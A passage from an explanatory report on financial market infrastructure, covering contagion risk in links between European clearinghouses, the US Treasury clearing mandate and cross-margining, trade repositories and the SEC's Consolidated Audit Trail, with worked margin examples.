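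Cox and colleagues measure average exposure but not contagion, the spread of a failure from one clearinghouse to another. A link could therefore reduce the average loss but make a rare disaster worse.

### How a loss could cross a link

ESMA begins with the simplest case. Clearinghouse A has one member, whose whole position came through a link with clearinghouse B, and both clearinghouses calculate margin the same way. If the member fails, A covers the loss in the usual way and continues to pay B. B uses the margin it holds from A only if A runs out of money, and loses money only if that margin is not enough.

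Suppose A's resources cover 99.9% of possible losses, and the margin B holds covers 99%. According to ESMA, a loss then spreads only if a 1% event follows a 0.1% event. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a one in 100,000 chance, assuming the member has already defaulted.

This is probably too optimistic. The 1% describes normal conditions, but a price movement large enough to bankrupt a clearinghouse would probably come in a crisis, when further large movements are more likely. If the chance of exceeding B's margin rose to 20% in a crisis, the combined probability would be one in 5,000. ESMA also leaves out other ways for a clearinghouse to fail, such as losses on its investments.

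The protection can improve when A has several members. If one has bought 100 across the link and another has sold 60, A collects margin on both positions, but B collects margin from A only on the difference of 40. When both clearinghouses calculate margin the same way and every position crosses the link, A always holds at least as much margin from its members as it owes B.

This can change if only part of a member's position crosses the link. For example, a member of A may hold two positions that almost offset each other, one with another member of A and one with a member of B. A sees both positions, so it asks the member for only 20. B sees only the position that crossed the link, so it asks A for 100.

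The shortfall can be larger with three clearinghouses. Suppose the member's two offsetting positions both cross links, one to B and the other to C. A again holds 20 from its member, but B and C each see only a one-way position and require 100 from A. A must post 200 and find 180 of it elsewhere. B and C also post margin to A, but A needs that margin to protect itself if they fail.

ESMA calls this risk "under-collateralisation". If A finds the extra 180, B and C are well protected and the main problem is the cost. If A doesn't, the links are less safe than the small margin of A's member suggests.

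Mägerle and Nellen found in 2011 that the method European clearinghouses then used to manage risks between them could spread losses, particularly when more than two were linked. New guidelines would remove this danger but require more collateral than an efficient system needs. Their paper also discusses ways to contain the risk with less collateral.

### Different margin models and re-used collateral

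A shortfall can also arise when two linked clearinghouses calculate margin differently. For example, if a clearinghouse using LCH's method were linked to one using CME's, the one whose method requires less margin would collect $3.2 million from its member on Patel's $100 million swap but owe $3.6 million to the other clearinghouse.

Offsets can make the difference larger. Suppose a member's new trade across the link reduces the risk of its other positions. If A recognises the offset but B does not, A returns some of the member's margin while B asks A for more, so A has less collateral when it needs to post more.

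A clearinghouse that is short of collateral may want to pass its members' margin on to the linked clearinghouse. But the same collateral then has to cover two risks. If a member posts 100 to clearinghouse A and A passes it to clearinghouse B, A no longer has the 100 to use if the member defaults. A is therefore more likely to fail, and ESMA accepts that this probably makes a loss more likely to spread.

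Even if A has enough collateral, it may be the wrong type. If A's members post bonds but B accepts only cash, A has to borrow cash against the bonds, possibly during a crisis.

Regulators disagreed about whether EMIR allowed clearinghouses to re-use margin in this way. The Bank of England decided that British clearinghouses should not do it. ESMA's lawyers concluded that the law permits it if the national regulator agrees and the clearinghouse covers the extra risk. The clearinghouse must still be able to survive the failure of its two largest members without counting the re-used collateral.

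Clearinghouses can fill these gaps by charging extra margin, giving smaller discounts for offsetting positions, or keeping a separate pool of cash. They also tell each other about changes to their margin models. PostTrade 360's *Interoperability of CCPs in Europe is fragile* describes a permanent fund that SIX x-clear set up for its debts to other clearinghouses. A SIX manager quoted there says such measures should be enough if another clearinghouse or the two largest members fail in extreme but plausible conditions.

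Some clearinghouses enlarge their default fund instead. This gives them more money to survive a default, but members who never use the link have to contribute too.

### How much risk the links carry

ESMA also examined the margin in two arrangements at three month-ends up to October 2015. In one arrangement, the margin that clearinghouses posted to each other was similar to what individual members posted and made up a small fraction of all the collateral.

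In the other arrangement, inter-hub margin was significantly higher than any single member's margin. The members together still posted 1.5 to 2 times as much as the clearinghouses owed each other, so ESMA saw no significant shortfall. But the linked clearinghouse was by far the largest counterparty, and its failure would have mattered more than any one member's.

This could make links impractical for derivatives. *The challenges of derivatives central counterparty interoperability arrangements*, a paper in the Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures, argues that linked clearinghouses quickly become each other's largest members. Very large members have to post extra margin, and the paper finds no obvious source for it. Exposures on derivatives can also last for years, compared with days for share trades, so the European record with shares is weak evidence that links would be safe for longer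 contracts.

In most of the links ESMA examined, clearinghouses collected inter-hub margin from their members. They aimed to charge each member according to its use of the link, but ESMA admits that it is hard to tell how much of a member's position came through a link. Clearinghouses therefore charged each member in proportion to its total margin on the trading platform, even if it traded only with other members of its own clearinghouse.

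A clearinghouse also may not know which members are responsible for its debt to a linked clearinghouse. That would make it hard to give those members a reason to use the link less when it becomes risky.

### The ESRB's warnings and ESMA's reply

In its 2016 report, the ESRB accepted that links improve netting but warned that they make risk management more complex and create a direct channel for contagion. It was most concerned about the default of a linked clearinghouse. It asked for adequate financial resources and proper monitoring, including information sharing between linked clearinghouses and their regulators.

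The ESRB's second report, published in early 2019, added the concern that a link can obscure a clearinghouse's view of the trading positions of firms that are not its members. A&O Shearman describes this as a key risk. B can be exposed to the failure of A's largest member without knowing who that member is or what else it holds. Before the link, that firm might have had to join B, which would then have seen part of its position.

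A link therefore gives A a fuller view of its own member, but B may no longer see that firm at all and has to trust A's judgement. If A enforced its limits as poorly as Credit Suisse did with Archegos, B might learn of the problem only when A could not pay.

The 2019 report also criticised two gaps in the law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB report on interoperability arrangements between CCPs* (2019). EMIR did not make clear whether and when clearinghouses could link for derivatives, and a planned EU law on rescuing failing clearinghouses did not explain how it would apply to linked ones.

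Because of the second gap, rescuing one clearinghouse could spread losses to another. Suppose a failing clearinghouse covers part of its losses by paying a linked clearinghouse only 80 of the 100 it owes. The linked clearinghouse still owes its own members the full 100, so it loses 20 even though none of its members has defaulted. The ESRB warned that tools of this kind must not force a second clearinghouse "over the cliff", according to *European lawmakers urged to prevent CCP contagion risk*.

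The ESRB wanted an exemption to prevent this. A&O Shearman's *Council of the European Union publishes working paper* reports that the Council, which represents EU governments, took up the idea. CCP Global describes a 2020 paper, drafted under the Croatian presidency, that would have required clearinghouses to identify and rule out rescue measures that could push a linked clearinghouse into a rescue of its own. Giuseppe Insalaco of the ESRB also suggested that a clearinghouse's rules could let it pass such demands on to its members. That would protect the clearinghouse, but its members would bear a loss caused by a failure elsewhere.

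ESMA was more reassuring in its March 2016 report, published about six weeks after the ESRB's first. It agreed that collateral shortfalls could occur, but concluded that existing guidelines addressed them and that clearinghouses had adequate safeguards, even where they re-used collateral. Regulators had approved every link when they authorised the EU clearinghouses involved.

These conclusions are partly compatible because the two bodies studied different questions. ESMA assumed that each clearinghouse's own risk management was sound and complied with EMIR, and it left out rescues because the EU had no common rules for them. The ESRB asked what would happen if a clearinghouse failed despite EMIR's rules. ESMA's evidence supports the view that links are well protected against a member's ordinary default, but it is little help in assessing the ESRB's main worry.

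### Whether a link has ever passed on a loss

No European link is known to have passed a loss from one clearinghouse to another. ESMA reported in 2016 that none of the links covered by EMIR had "raised any specific issues" since regulators reassessed them, but that statement covers two years at most and does not mention losses.

The longer record is also encouraging. The Italian bond link was open when Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, and ESMA's account of it mentions no loss. But no linked European clearinghouse has failed, so links are untested in the situation that most concerns the ESRB. ESMA considers this danger extremely rare, so it could easily go unseen for 20 years.

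### The links in 2026 and the proposed ban on preferred clearing

The last detailed public count of these links appears to be in the ESRB's 2019 report, which listed five arrangements among EuroCCP, CC&G, LCH Ltd, LCH SA and SIX x-clear, including SIX x-clear's Norwegian branch. Since then, the exchange group Cboe has bought EuroCCP, Euronext has bought CC&G, and Brexit has taken LCH Ltd outside the EU. It is unclear how many of the five remain in use. At least some links evidently survived until late 2025, because the European Commission then proposed a rule about trades that could use them.

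The rule would ban "preferred clearing", in which an exchange sends a trade to its usual clearinghouse unless the buyer and seller have chosen the same alternative. If firms responsible for 30% of trading chose the alternative, and buyers and sellers were matched at random, both sides would have chosen it in only 9% of trades. Each of those firms would still have to clear 70% of its trades at the usual clearinghouse, so its positions would remain split between the two.

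The Commission published the proposal on 4 December 2025 as part of a large package to integrate EU financial markets (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision*, 2025). According to Arendt's *EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post trading infrastructures*, the ban would apply when the two parties choose different clearinghouses that are already linked to each other and already have access to the platform. The exchange would then have to let the trade use the link.

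The package would also make it harder for an exchange or clearinghouse to refuse access. According to BNP Paribas' *Key takeaways*, either could refuse only if access would create a systemic risk or threaten orderly markets.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced on 9 October that governments had agreed their position on the package. Talks then moved to the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). The Council's version would put major EU clearinghouses under ESMA's direct supervision. One supervisor could then examine both sides of a link within the EU, but it would still not directly supervise LCH Ltd or SIX x-clear.

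Some large banks want to go further than the Commission's ban, which would send more trades across existing links but would not require anyone to build new ones. Later in October, Clancy (2026) reported in *Industry urges EU exchanges to solve equity post-trade frictions* that Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan had joined calls to make links between share clearinghouses compulsory. Either change could let more firms keep their positions in one place, but could also increase the amounts that clearinghouses owe each other.

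## US Treasury clearing: a mandate served by three clearinghouses

In the $31 trillion market for Treasury securities, the US government's bonds, regulators are requiring firms to use a clearinghouse but letting them choose which one. FICC, ICE Clear Credit and CME Securities Clearing are competing for the business.

The SEC adopted the rule in December 2023, partly because the market had seized up in 2020, when investors rushed to raise cash at the start of the pandemic.

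### What the rule requires

The rule covers cash trades, in which one party buys Treasuries from another, and repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. In a repo, the borrower sells Treasuries to the lender and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. The lender calls the same deal a reverse repo.

Clearing becomes compulsory for eligible cash trades on 31 December 2026 and for eligible repos on 30 June 2027. The SEC set these dates in February 2025, when it postponed both deadlines by a year, and repeated them in an August 2026 update, *SEC Updates on Work Toward Treasury Clearing* (Markets Media, 2026). Its latest changes, in October, affect only which repos the rule covers.

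The SEC enforces the rule through the clearinghouses. Each clearinghouse must require its direct members to clear all their eligible trades and must monitor whether they do, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Provides a Path for Private Funds to Access Treasury Clearing* (2026). A repo can therefore fall under the rule even if only one side is a member. The requirement for cash trades is narrower and mainly covers members' trades with other dealers and brokers.

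The mandate's reach was controversial abroad, because two foreign firms might have to clear a repo in the United States if one of them was a member of a clearinghouse there. *Central Clearing Implementation* (U.S. Treasury, 2026), a presentation by a committee of market participants that advises the department, describes the dispute. International banks wanted an exemption, while a group representing the largest US banks warned that an exemption could split the market and help firms evade the rule.

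On 30 October 2026, the SEC exempted some foreign repos and some repos between affiliated companies from the clearing mandate. According to *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (Gayed, 2026), a big bank's foreign desks can keep repos with foreign clients out of clearing up to a 25% cap, which falls in stages to 10% after June 2030.

Before the mandate, about 25% of cash trades and 45% of repos went through a clearinghouse. Patel cites estimates that the mandate will raise these shares to roughly 65% and 77%. Voluntary clearing would probably not have reached those levels. *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) shows that the cleared share of repos peaked at 53% and then fell to about 46%.

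The largest banks caused most of the fall. They cleared 55% of their repos in December 2025 but about 45% in the following months. Regulators use year-end figures to set an extra capital requirement for these banks. Clearing improves those figures, so the banks may have temporarily cleared more to reduce the requirement.

### One incumbent and two newcomers

FICC, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, has cleared Treasuries since 1986 and repos since 1995. It had no competitor until February 2026, when ICE Clear Credit opened a Treasury service.

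The SEC approved CME's new clearing company, CME Securities Clearing, in December 2025. *CME to Launch Treasury Clearing Weeks Before SEC Mandate Takes Effect* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the company's opening slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and then to 7 December, 24 days before the cash deadline. In late October, CME was still aiming for that date, subject to regulatory approval (EconoTimes, *CME Targets Dec. 7, 2026, Launch for New Clearing Agency*, 2026).

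FICC still clears most of the market. It handles more than $1.2 trillion of cash trades a day and expects the mandate to add $300 billion to $400 billion. In August 2026, the Office of Financial Research described FICC as the only clearinghouse operating for Treasury repos.

### The $34.5 billion estimate

Large banks have to hold capital in proportion to their total assets, however safe those assets are, so every repo loan on a bank's balance sheet adds to the capital it must hold. Accounting rules let a bank offset a repo against a reverse repo only if both are with the same counterparty and end on the same day.

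Suppose a dealer borrows $100 million from a money market fund and lends $100 million to a hedge fund, both until Friday. Without clearing, the dealer has two counterparties, so both loans count in full. If FICC clears both, it becomes the counterparty on each, and the loans cancel out.

*How Will Central Clearing Impact the Repo Market?* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) applies this test to the repos of six of the largest US banks between January and August 2025. At the end of the period, the banks had $747 billion of repos and $634 billion of reverse repos after netting. If the rule had been in force, each figure would have been $207 billion lower, freeing an average of $34.5 billion of balance-sheet capacity per bank.

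The calculation assumes that firms would have made the same trades under the rule. It also assumes a single clearinghouse, which was accurate in 2025, when FICC was the only one. But a repo at FICC cannot cancel a reverse repo at CME Securities Clearing, so the $34.5 billion estimates what banks gain if everybody clears in the same place. If all the lenders used FICC and all the borrowers used CME, the dealers between them would gain none of it and would lose the netting they already get at FICC.

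Even the full amount would not transform the market. Bowman, Huh and Infante (2024), in *Balance-Sheet Netting in U.S. Treasury Markets and Central Clearing*, concluded that wider clearing would have only limited effects on banks' ratio of capital to assets. The two findings are compatible because $34.5 billion is a small part of a balance sheet that may run to trillions.

### More capacity or less netting

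The U.S. Treasury committee expects the two new clearinghouses to bring more competition, better risk management and greater resilience, and says they could increase clearing capacity and netting. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, makes a similar case, though CME stands to gain.

Glenn Handley, a former banker who runs the consultancy SecFin Solutions, warns that if borrowers and lenders use different clearinghouses, "netting efficiency collapses and collateral demands multiply". The DESK's *US Treasury clearing readiness assessed* (2026) quotes the warning from his post.

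Both can be right about netting because they concern different trades. A hedge fund that holds Treasuries and has sold Treasury futures can gain from clearing both with CME. But the dealer that lends to that fund loses netting if it borrows the money from a lender at FICC.

Patel considers this split plausible. Hedge funds already clear futures at CME, while money market funds lend through FICC and may prefer to stay there. Dealers would then have lopsided positions at each clearinghouse, as they did in dollar swaps, and might charge customers different prices depending on where they clear.

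Patel expects little or no price gap for cash trades, which usually settle the next day, but thinks one could appear for repos that last days or weeks, because the dealer must fund margin for longer. More than half of outstanding repos are overnight, which limits the cost of funding margin but not the balance-sheet cost, since even two overnight loans cannot offset each other if they are at different clearinghouses.

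The argument about capacity has some support. A dealer that borrowed from a money market fund through FICC used to post margin to FICC in addition to providing collateral for the loan. FICC now offers a service in which it takes a claim on that collateral instead of margin. The SEC approved the service in December 2025, the same month as CME's application. Competition may have encouraged FICC to change, but FICC also had to prepare for the mandate.

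A second clearinghouse adds resilience only for firms that can switch to it. The U.S. Treasury committee notes that agreements between trading partners can take months or years to negotiate, and that it is still unclear what firms should do if a clearinghouse has an outage. *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* (Pielichata, 2025) reported that some clearing members were not ready to commit to a 2026 start when CME won approval. Many firms may have no practical alternative to FICC in the early months of the mandate.

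### How cross-margining works

Under a cross-margining agreement, two clearinghouses set margin on a member's offsetting positions as if they were one portfolio. FICC has had one since 2004 with CME's existing clearinghouse, which handles futures. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2023) sets out the method.

Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of Treasury notes through FICC. To protect itself against a fall in their price, it sells Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver Treasuries later at a price fixed now, through CME. With invented figures, the margin calculation goes like this:

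1. Each clearinghouse calculates its normal margin. FICC would ask for $2 million on the notes and CME for $2 million on the futures, or $4 million in total.
2. Each then runs both positions through its own model. FICC's model supports a reduction of 60%, and CME's supports 50%.
3. They both apply the smaller reduction, 50%. If it did not exceed a minimum, initially 1%, the dealer would get no reduction.
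4. The dealer posts $1 million at each, or $2 million in total.

A single clearinghouse using FICC's model would have required $1.6 million in margin, so cross-margining recovers most of the netting in this example. When FICC tested the method on the few members that then used cross-margining, the average margin reduction ranged from zero to 36.6%.

The notes stay at FICC and the futures at CME, so nothing has to cross an interoperability link. Cross-margining also lets each clearinghouse see the other half of the hedge.

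Cross-margining does not restore everything that a single clearinghouse offers. The dealer still has two counterparties, so it cannot cancel a repo at one against a reverse repo at the other on its balance sheet. Cross-margining also covers only the products named in the agreement. CME Group (2026) has announced offsets between its own two clearinghouses, in addition to the existing offsets between its futures clearinghouse and FICC. It mentions none between FICC and CME Securities Clearing, the two that will compete for Treasury trades.

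### What the clearinghouses promise each other

FICC holds only $1 million of margin on the notes, so it depends on the futures at CME to cover any larger loss. Suppose the dealer fails and Treasury prices fall, so that the notes lose $3 million and the futures gain $2.8 million. The combined loss is only $200,000, but FICC on its own is $2 million short because the futures gain is at CME.

The agreement requires FICC and CME to first try in good faith to sell or transfer the positions together, then share the overall result. If each is responsible for half, each loses $100,000, so CME pays FICC $2.9 million. They also pass gains to each other during the sale so that FICC does not run short of cash while it waits for CME's payment.

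Alternatively, one clearinghouse can buy the other's positions and take on the combined gain or loss. If the clearinghouses have to sell their positions separately, the one with a gain pays the other the smaller of the gain and the loss. Counting only the positions, CME would pay $2.8 million, and the dealer's margin would cover FICC's remaining loss of $200,000.

If only FICC suspended the dealer, CME would have to make the dealer repay both reductions, keeping its own $1 million and passing the other $1 million to FICC. If the dealer could not pay, both clearinghouses would have to suspend it and sell its positions.

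Cross-margining therefore exposes each clearinghouse somewhat to the other's failure. If CME failed at the same time as the dealer, FICC might be left with $1 million of margin against a $3 million loss. But this exposure is limited to the hedged positions of members they share, while a link between clearinghouses can create it on every trade that crosses the link.

### The extension to customers

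Until 2026, only clearing members and some of their affiliates could use the arrangement. In April, the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, approved its extension to customers. FOW (2026) reported in June that CME said the extension was already live. Hedge funds are likely to benefit because many hold Treasuries and futures that offset each other.

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2025) describes the conditions for the reduction. A customer's broker must belong to both clearinghouses and be registered for both securities and futures. FICC and CME calculate the reduction separately for each customer, so one fund's Treasuries cannot offset another fund's futures. If the broker fails, the clearinghouses cannot use customers' positions or margin to pay the broker's own debts, and they can move customers to another clearing member. In return, customers give up some of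 the priority they would otherwise have in a securities broker's bankruptcy.

CME Group says its arrangement with FICC saves a total of more than $2 billion of margin a day. But banks may not be able to pass on the full benefit. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, warned in *A Critical Step To Efficient Treasury Clearing* (2026) that capital rules did not recognise the offset between repos and futures. Regulators proposed in March to allow netting across products, but ISDA considers their formula too conservative. A customer could therefore post less margin while its bank still had to hold capital as if much of the risk remained.

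### Will the market concentrate on one clearinghouse?

Patel's August 2026 letter for the Chicago Fed uses the swaps mandate as a guide to what may happen in Treasuries. By the end of 2024, clearinghouses handled about 87% of interest-rate swaps by notional value, and LCH dominated customer clearing of dollar swaps. Patel suggests that clearing may have the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If Treasuries follow the pattern of swaps, most of the business will concentrate in fewer clearinghouses over time.

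The SEC's rule does not favour any particular clearinghouse, but it makes many firms start clearing at about the same time. Each can net the most where its trading partners already clear, which gives FICC a large advantage. FICC's agreement with CME adds to this advantage by letting a hedge fund stay at FICC and still offset its Treasuries against futures at CME. Without the agreement, the chance to offset them would be a strong reason to move to CME Securities Clearing.

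The swaps market is only one precedent, and its early years were a poor guide to the outcome. CME at first gained more customer business than LCH, which pulled ahead only from 2016. The repo market could also develop differently because repos are so short. Leaving LCH is costly for a firm with ten-year swaps there, but a firm with overnight repos could move nearly all of them within days. A newcomer could therefore win business from FICC more easily, but the market could also shift more easily to a single clearinghouse.

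Patel finds it unclear whether the new clearinghouses will compete by requiring less margin, but expects the mandate to give supervisors a more centralised view of borrowing and defaults. With three clearinghouses, supervisors would still have to combine records to get that view. The SEC is well placed to do this because all three are registered with it.

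## Trade repositories and the Consolidated Audit Trail: combining the records of rival hubs

Supervisors can see a whole market by having its rival hubs all report to a common database, called a shared record. This does not require merging or linking the hubs, and the hubs do not take on each other's risk.

In the earlier example of three unconnected hubs, a shared record would let a supervisor see that the three debts form a circle. But the record cannot net those debts, so each hub would still need margin against its 100.

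Regulators have made two large attempts to combine the records of rival hubs since the financial crisis. For derivatives, they allowed many databases to open and then looked for a way to combine them. For US shares and options, they made rival exchanges build a single database together.

### How derivatives records ended up in 25 databases

After the crisis, the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all privately traded derivatives to trade repositories, which are databases that store the details of each contract. Unlike a clearinghouse, a repository never becomes a party to the contracts, so it loses nothing if one of the parties fails.

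The G20 did not create a single global repository. Each government wrote its own reporting law and wanted the records where its own regulators could demand them. Several companies ran repositories as a business, and some of these repositories handled only certain types of derivative.

By September 2014, 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions had opened or announced plans to open, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB 2014), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20. The derivatives industry had warned earlier that year that having so many repositories would make the data hard to combine. ISDA (2014) pointed out that the records were split by product type as well as by country.

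### Why nobody could simply add up the data

Suppose a French bank and an American bank agree to a swap on $100 million. The French bank reports it to a repository in Europe, and the American bank reports it to one in the United States. Both databases are correct, but adding their totals counts the swap twice, as $200 million. If a clearinghouse then takes over the swap, it replaces the original contract with two, one with each bank. This step, called novation, can inflate the total again.

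A supervisor with both full records can delete the duplicate only if the two reports share a reference number. With only each repository's total, the supervisor cannot tell how much to subtract.

Missing identifiers cause a different error. Suppose a hedge fund appears under its legal name in one repository and under a bank's internal code in another. If the first shows that it bought $100 million of credit protection and the second shows that it sold $100 million, its positions offset, but a supervisor sees two funds with opposite bets. If both show that it sold $100 million, the supervisor sees two medium-sized sellers instead of one large one. The second mistake is more dangerous because it hides the kind of concentration that Archegos's banks missed.

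Repositories also used different formats. One might store the type of contract as a code and another as a written description, so anyone comparing the records had to translate them first.

The law could prevent a comparison. Confidentiality rules in some countries stopped banks from naming their customers to a foreign repository, so the banks left the name out or replaced it with a code. The United States at first required foreign regulators to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could get data from an American repository. Many had no power to make such a promise, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2015.

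### What the Financial Stability Board recommended

The FSB compared three ways to combine the records:

- **A physically central database.** Every repository would send a copy of its data to one place, where staff would clean and combine it.
- **A logically central system.** The data would stay in the repositories, but a central service would find and combine the relevant records when a regulator asked for them.
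- **Separate collection.** Each regulator would gather raw data from the repositories and combine it alone.

*Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (Lovegrove, 2014) reports that the FSB found both central options highly preferable to separate collection. With separate collection, dozens of regulators would have to repeat the same work, and they might get different totals because they remove duplicates in different ways.

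The FSB also recommended starting work on a global system before common identifiers were ready, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary. But before launching a formal project, governments would have to study the necessary legal changes, decide who would govern the system and estimate its costs in more detail.

Some firms objected that the FSB was discussing methods of global aggregation before it had defined the purpose. The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes the Futures and Options Association, a trade body, which considered this premature. The objection was reasonable because different purposes require different data. A regulator can measure the size of the market using only totals without duplicates, but to find the next Archegos it needs named positions, which are much harder to share across borders.

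No global system of this kind appears to have opened since. Work on the identifiers that the FSB did not want to wait for has progressed further.

### Codes for firms, trades and products

Three codes now address the main problems with combining the data.

| Code | What it identifies | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | A company, fund or other legal entity | One firm appears to be several |
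| Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) | A single trade, with the same code in both parties' reports | One trade counts twice |
| Unique Product Identifier (UPI) | A type of contract | Identical contracts appear to be different |

The LEI is the most widely used. More than two million entities have one, and many financial regulations require it. The codes for trades and products took longer. International standard-setters published technical guidance on both in 2017. The product code became compulsory in US and EU derivatives reports only in 2024, 15 years after the G20 agreement.

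These codes let a supervisor who has the French and American banks' reports recognise that they describe the same swap. But an LEI identifies only one legal entity, and a large bank may consist of hundreds, so the supervisor also needs to know who owns whom. The transaction code works only if one party creates it and passes it to the other before they report.

The codes also don't give anyone the right to see the data, so they are most useful to a regulator that can already see several databases. Someone still has to add up the positions in time, as the Archegos case showed.

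### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A few shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. Shares traded on about ten exchanges and dozens of private venues, while futures on share indices traded in Chicago under a different regulator, the CFTC.

The event lasted less than an hour, but no regulator had a combined record of it. The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings after 12 days, but took almost five months to publish their final joint report, which came out on 1 October, according to an SEC statement (2010). Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, credited staff at both agencies with reconstructing the day by searching through data and interviewing traders, ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported.

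The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records regulators had before the Consolidated Audit Trail. For decades, the SEC and the exchanges sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, known as "blue sheets". An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and kept the name. Brokers generally have ten business days to answer, and their answers cover only completed trades.

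Separate systems recorded orders for Nasdaq shares and for options. Both began with legal settlements, in 1996 and 2000 respectively, and later expanded to cover more of the market. Combining these sources meant translating them into one format and then looking for details that two records shared. If there were none, staff had to match the records by hand or could not match them at all.

### How the audit trail follows an order

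The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) less than three weeks after the flash crash and adopted the rule in 2012. The exchanges had to build the system with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

Exchanges and brokers report each step in an order's life, from its arrival to its execution, change or cancellation. For example, suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares:

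1. Broker A reports the order under its own reference number, A1.
2. Broker A passes the order to Broker B. Both report this, and B gives the order a new number, B7.
3. Broker B sends 600 shares of the order to one exchange and 400 to another. B and the two exchanges report these steps.
4. The first exchange fills its 600. The second fills 100, and B cancels the remaining 300.

The central database matches the reports from both sides of each step. It then gives the whole chain one number, so a regulator can find it all in one search. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". The blue sheets would have shown purchases of 600 and 100 shares but not the cancelled 300. Cancelled orders matter because some traders manipulate prices by placing large orders they never intend to fill.

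The system also links a customer's trades at different brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code, and a separate, secure part of the database converts that code again. A customer should therefore get the same final code whichever broker they use. This is less reliable for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and receive several codes.

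The CAT covers shares and listed options, but not futures or swaps. This gap is serious because the official account of the flash crash gives a central role to one firm's large sale of index futures in Chicago. In the Archegos case, the CAT could have recorded the shares that the banks bought, but not the swaps that led them to buy.

### Why it cannot stop a trade

The current timetable allows several days for reporting and correction.

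| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day after the trade | Exchanges and brokers report their data |
| Noon, one day after | The operator tells them about initial errors |
| 8 a.m., two days after | Regulators get the raw data |
| 8 a.m., three days after | Exchanges and brokers send corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators get corrected and linked data |

This is much faster than the five months it took after the flash crash, and it gives investigators a good basis for reconstructing a crash or proving manipulation. But regulators can see an order only after the trade is over. In a crash like the one in 2010, prices would have fallen and recovered before anybody had to file a report.

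Exchanges use simpler tools to intervene as trading happens. Soon after the flash crash, they began pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far within a few minutes. These pauses depend only on prices, which are public immediately, so the exchange does not have to know who is trading or why. A pause can stop a sudden fall, but it does not help identify a trader whose harmful activity leaves the price unmoved.

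Faster reporting would narrow the gap but not close it, because the parties report what they have already done. Even an instant report would arrive too late to block the first harmful order. It could help somebody block the next one, but only if that person had the power to instruct every exchange.

### What the record costs

In 2016, the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed several requirements, the exchanges reduced it to $188 million, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. These figures do not include what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

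Most of the overrun seems to come from the volume of data. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The cost per record was much lower than expected. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records, compared with $3.80 in the original plan. Options quotes, which computers update constantly, grew especially fast, from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to about 244 billion by March 2025.

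Some of the cost cuts have made the record less useful. Under changes the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchanges can delete most data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) adds that the changes reduce some processing and limit functions that regulators rarely use.

Rival hubs also have to agree on who controls a record they share. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even if the same company owns several exchanges. FINRA complains that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no votes, although the current funding plan makes buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers each pay a third of the cost. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, blames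 this structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

The dispute over who should pay went to court. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier funding plan after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis. The exchanges kept the system running with money they had already collected. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026, and the association soon challenged that plan too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

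### Privacy

The original plan would have put the names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers of millions of investors in one database. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The association also argues that collecting this information violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

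The SEC has met many of these objections. It stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and American investors' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

A regulator can still follow one customer's code across brokers, but has to ask a broker who the customer is. This protects privacy better than a central list of names, because the regulator has to make a specific request. However, it slows investigations and makes regulators rely on the blue sheets again, which also have privacy problems. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that a single blue-sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. The blue sheets also lack the codes that the CAT uses, so regulators cannot easily match the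 two. The SEC and the industry are discussing a replacement that would let a regulator send a CAT account code to a broker and get back the customer's identity.

### The plan for the SEC to take over

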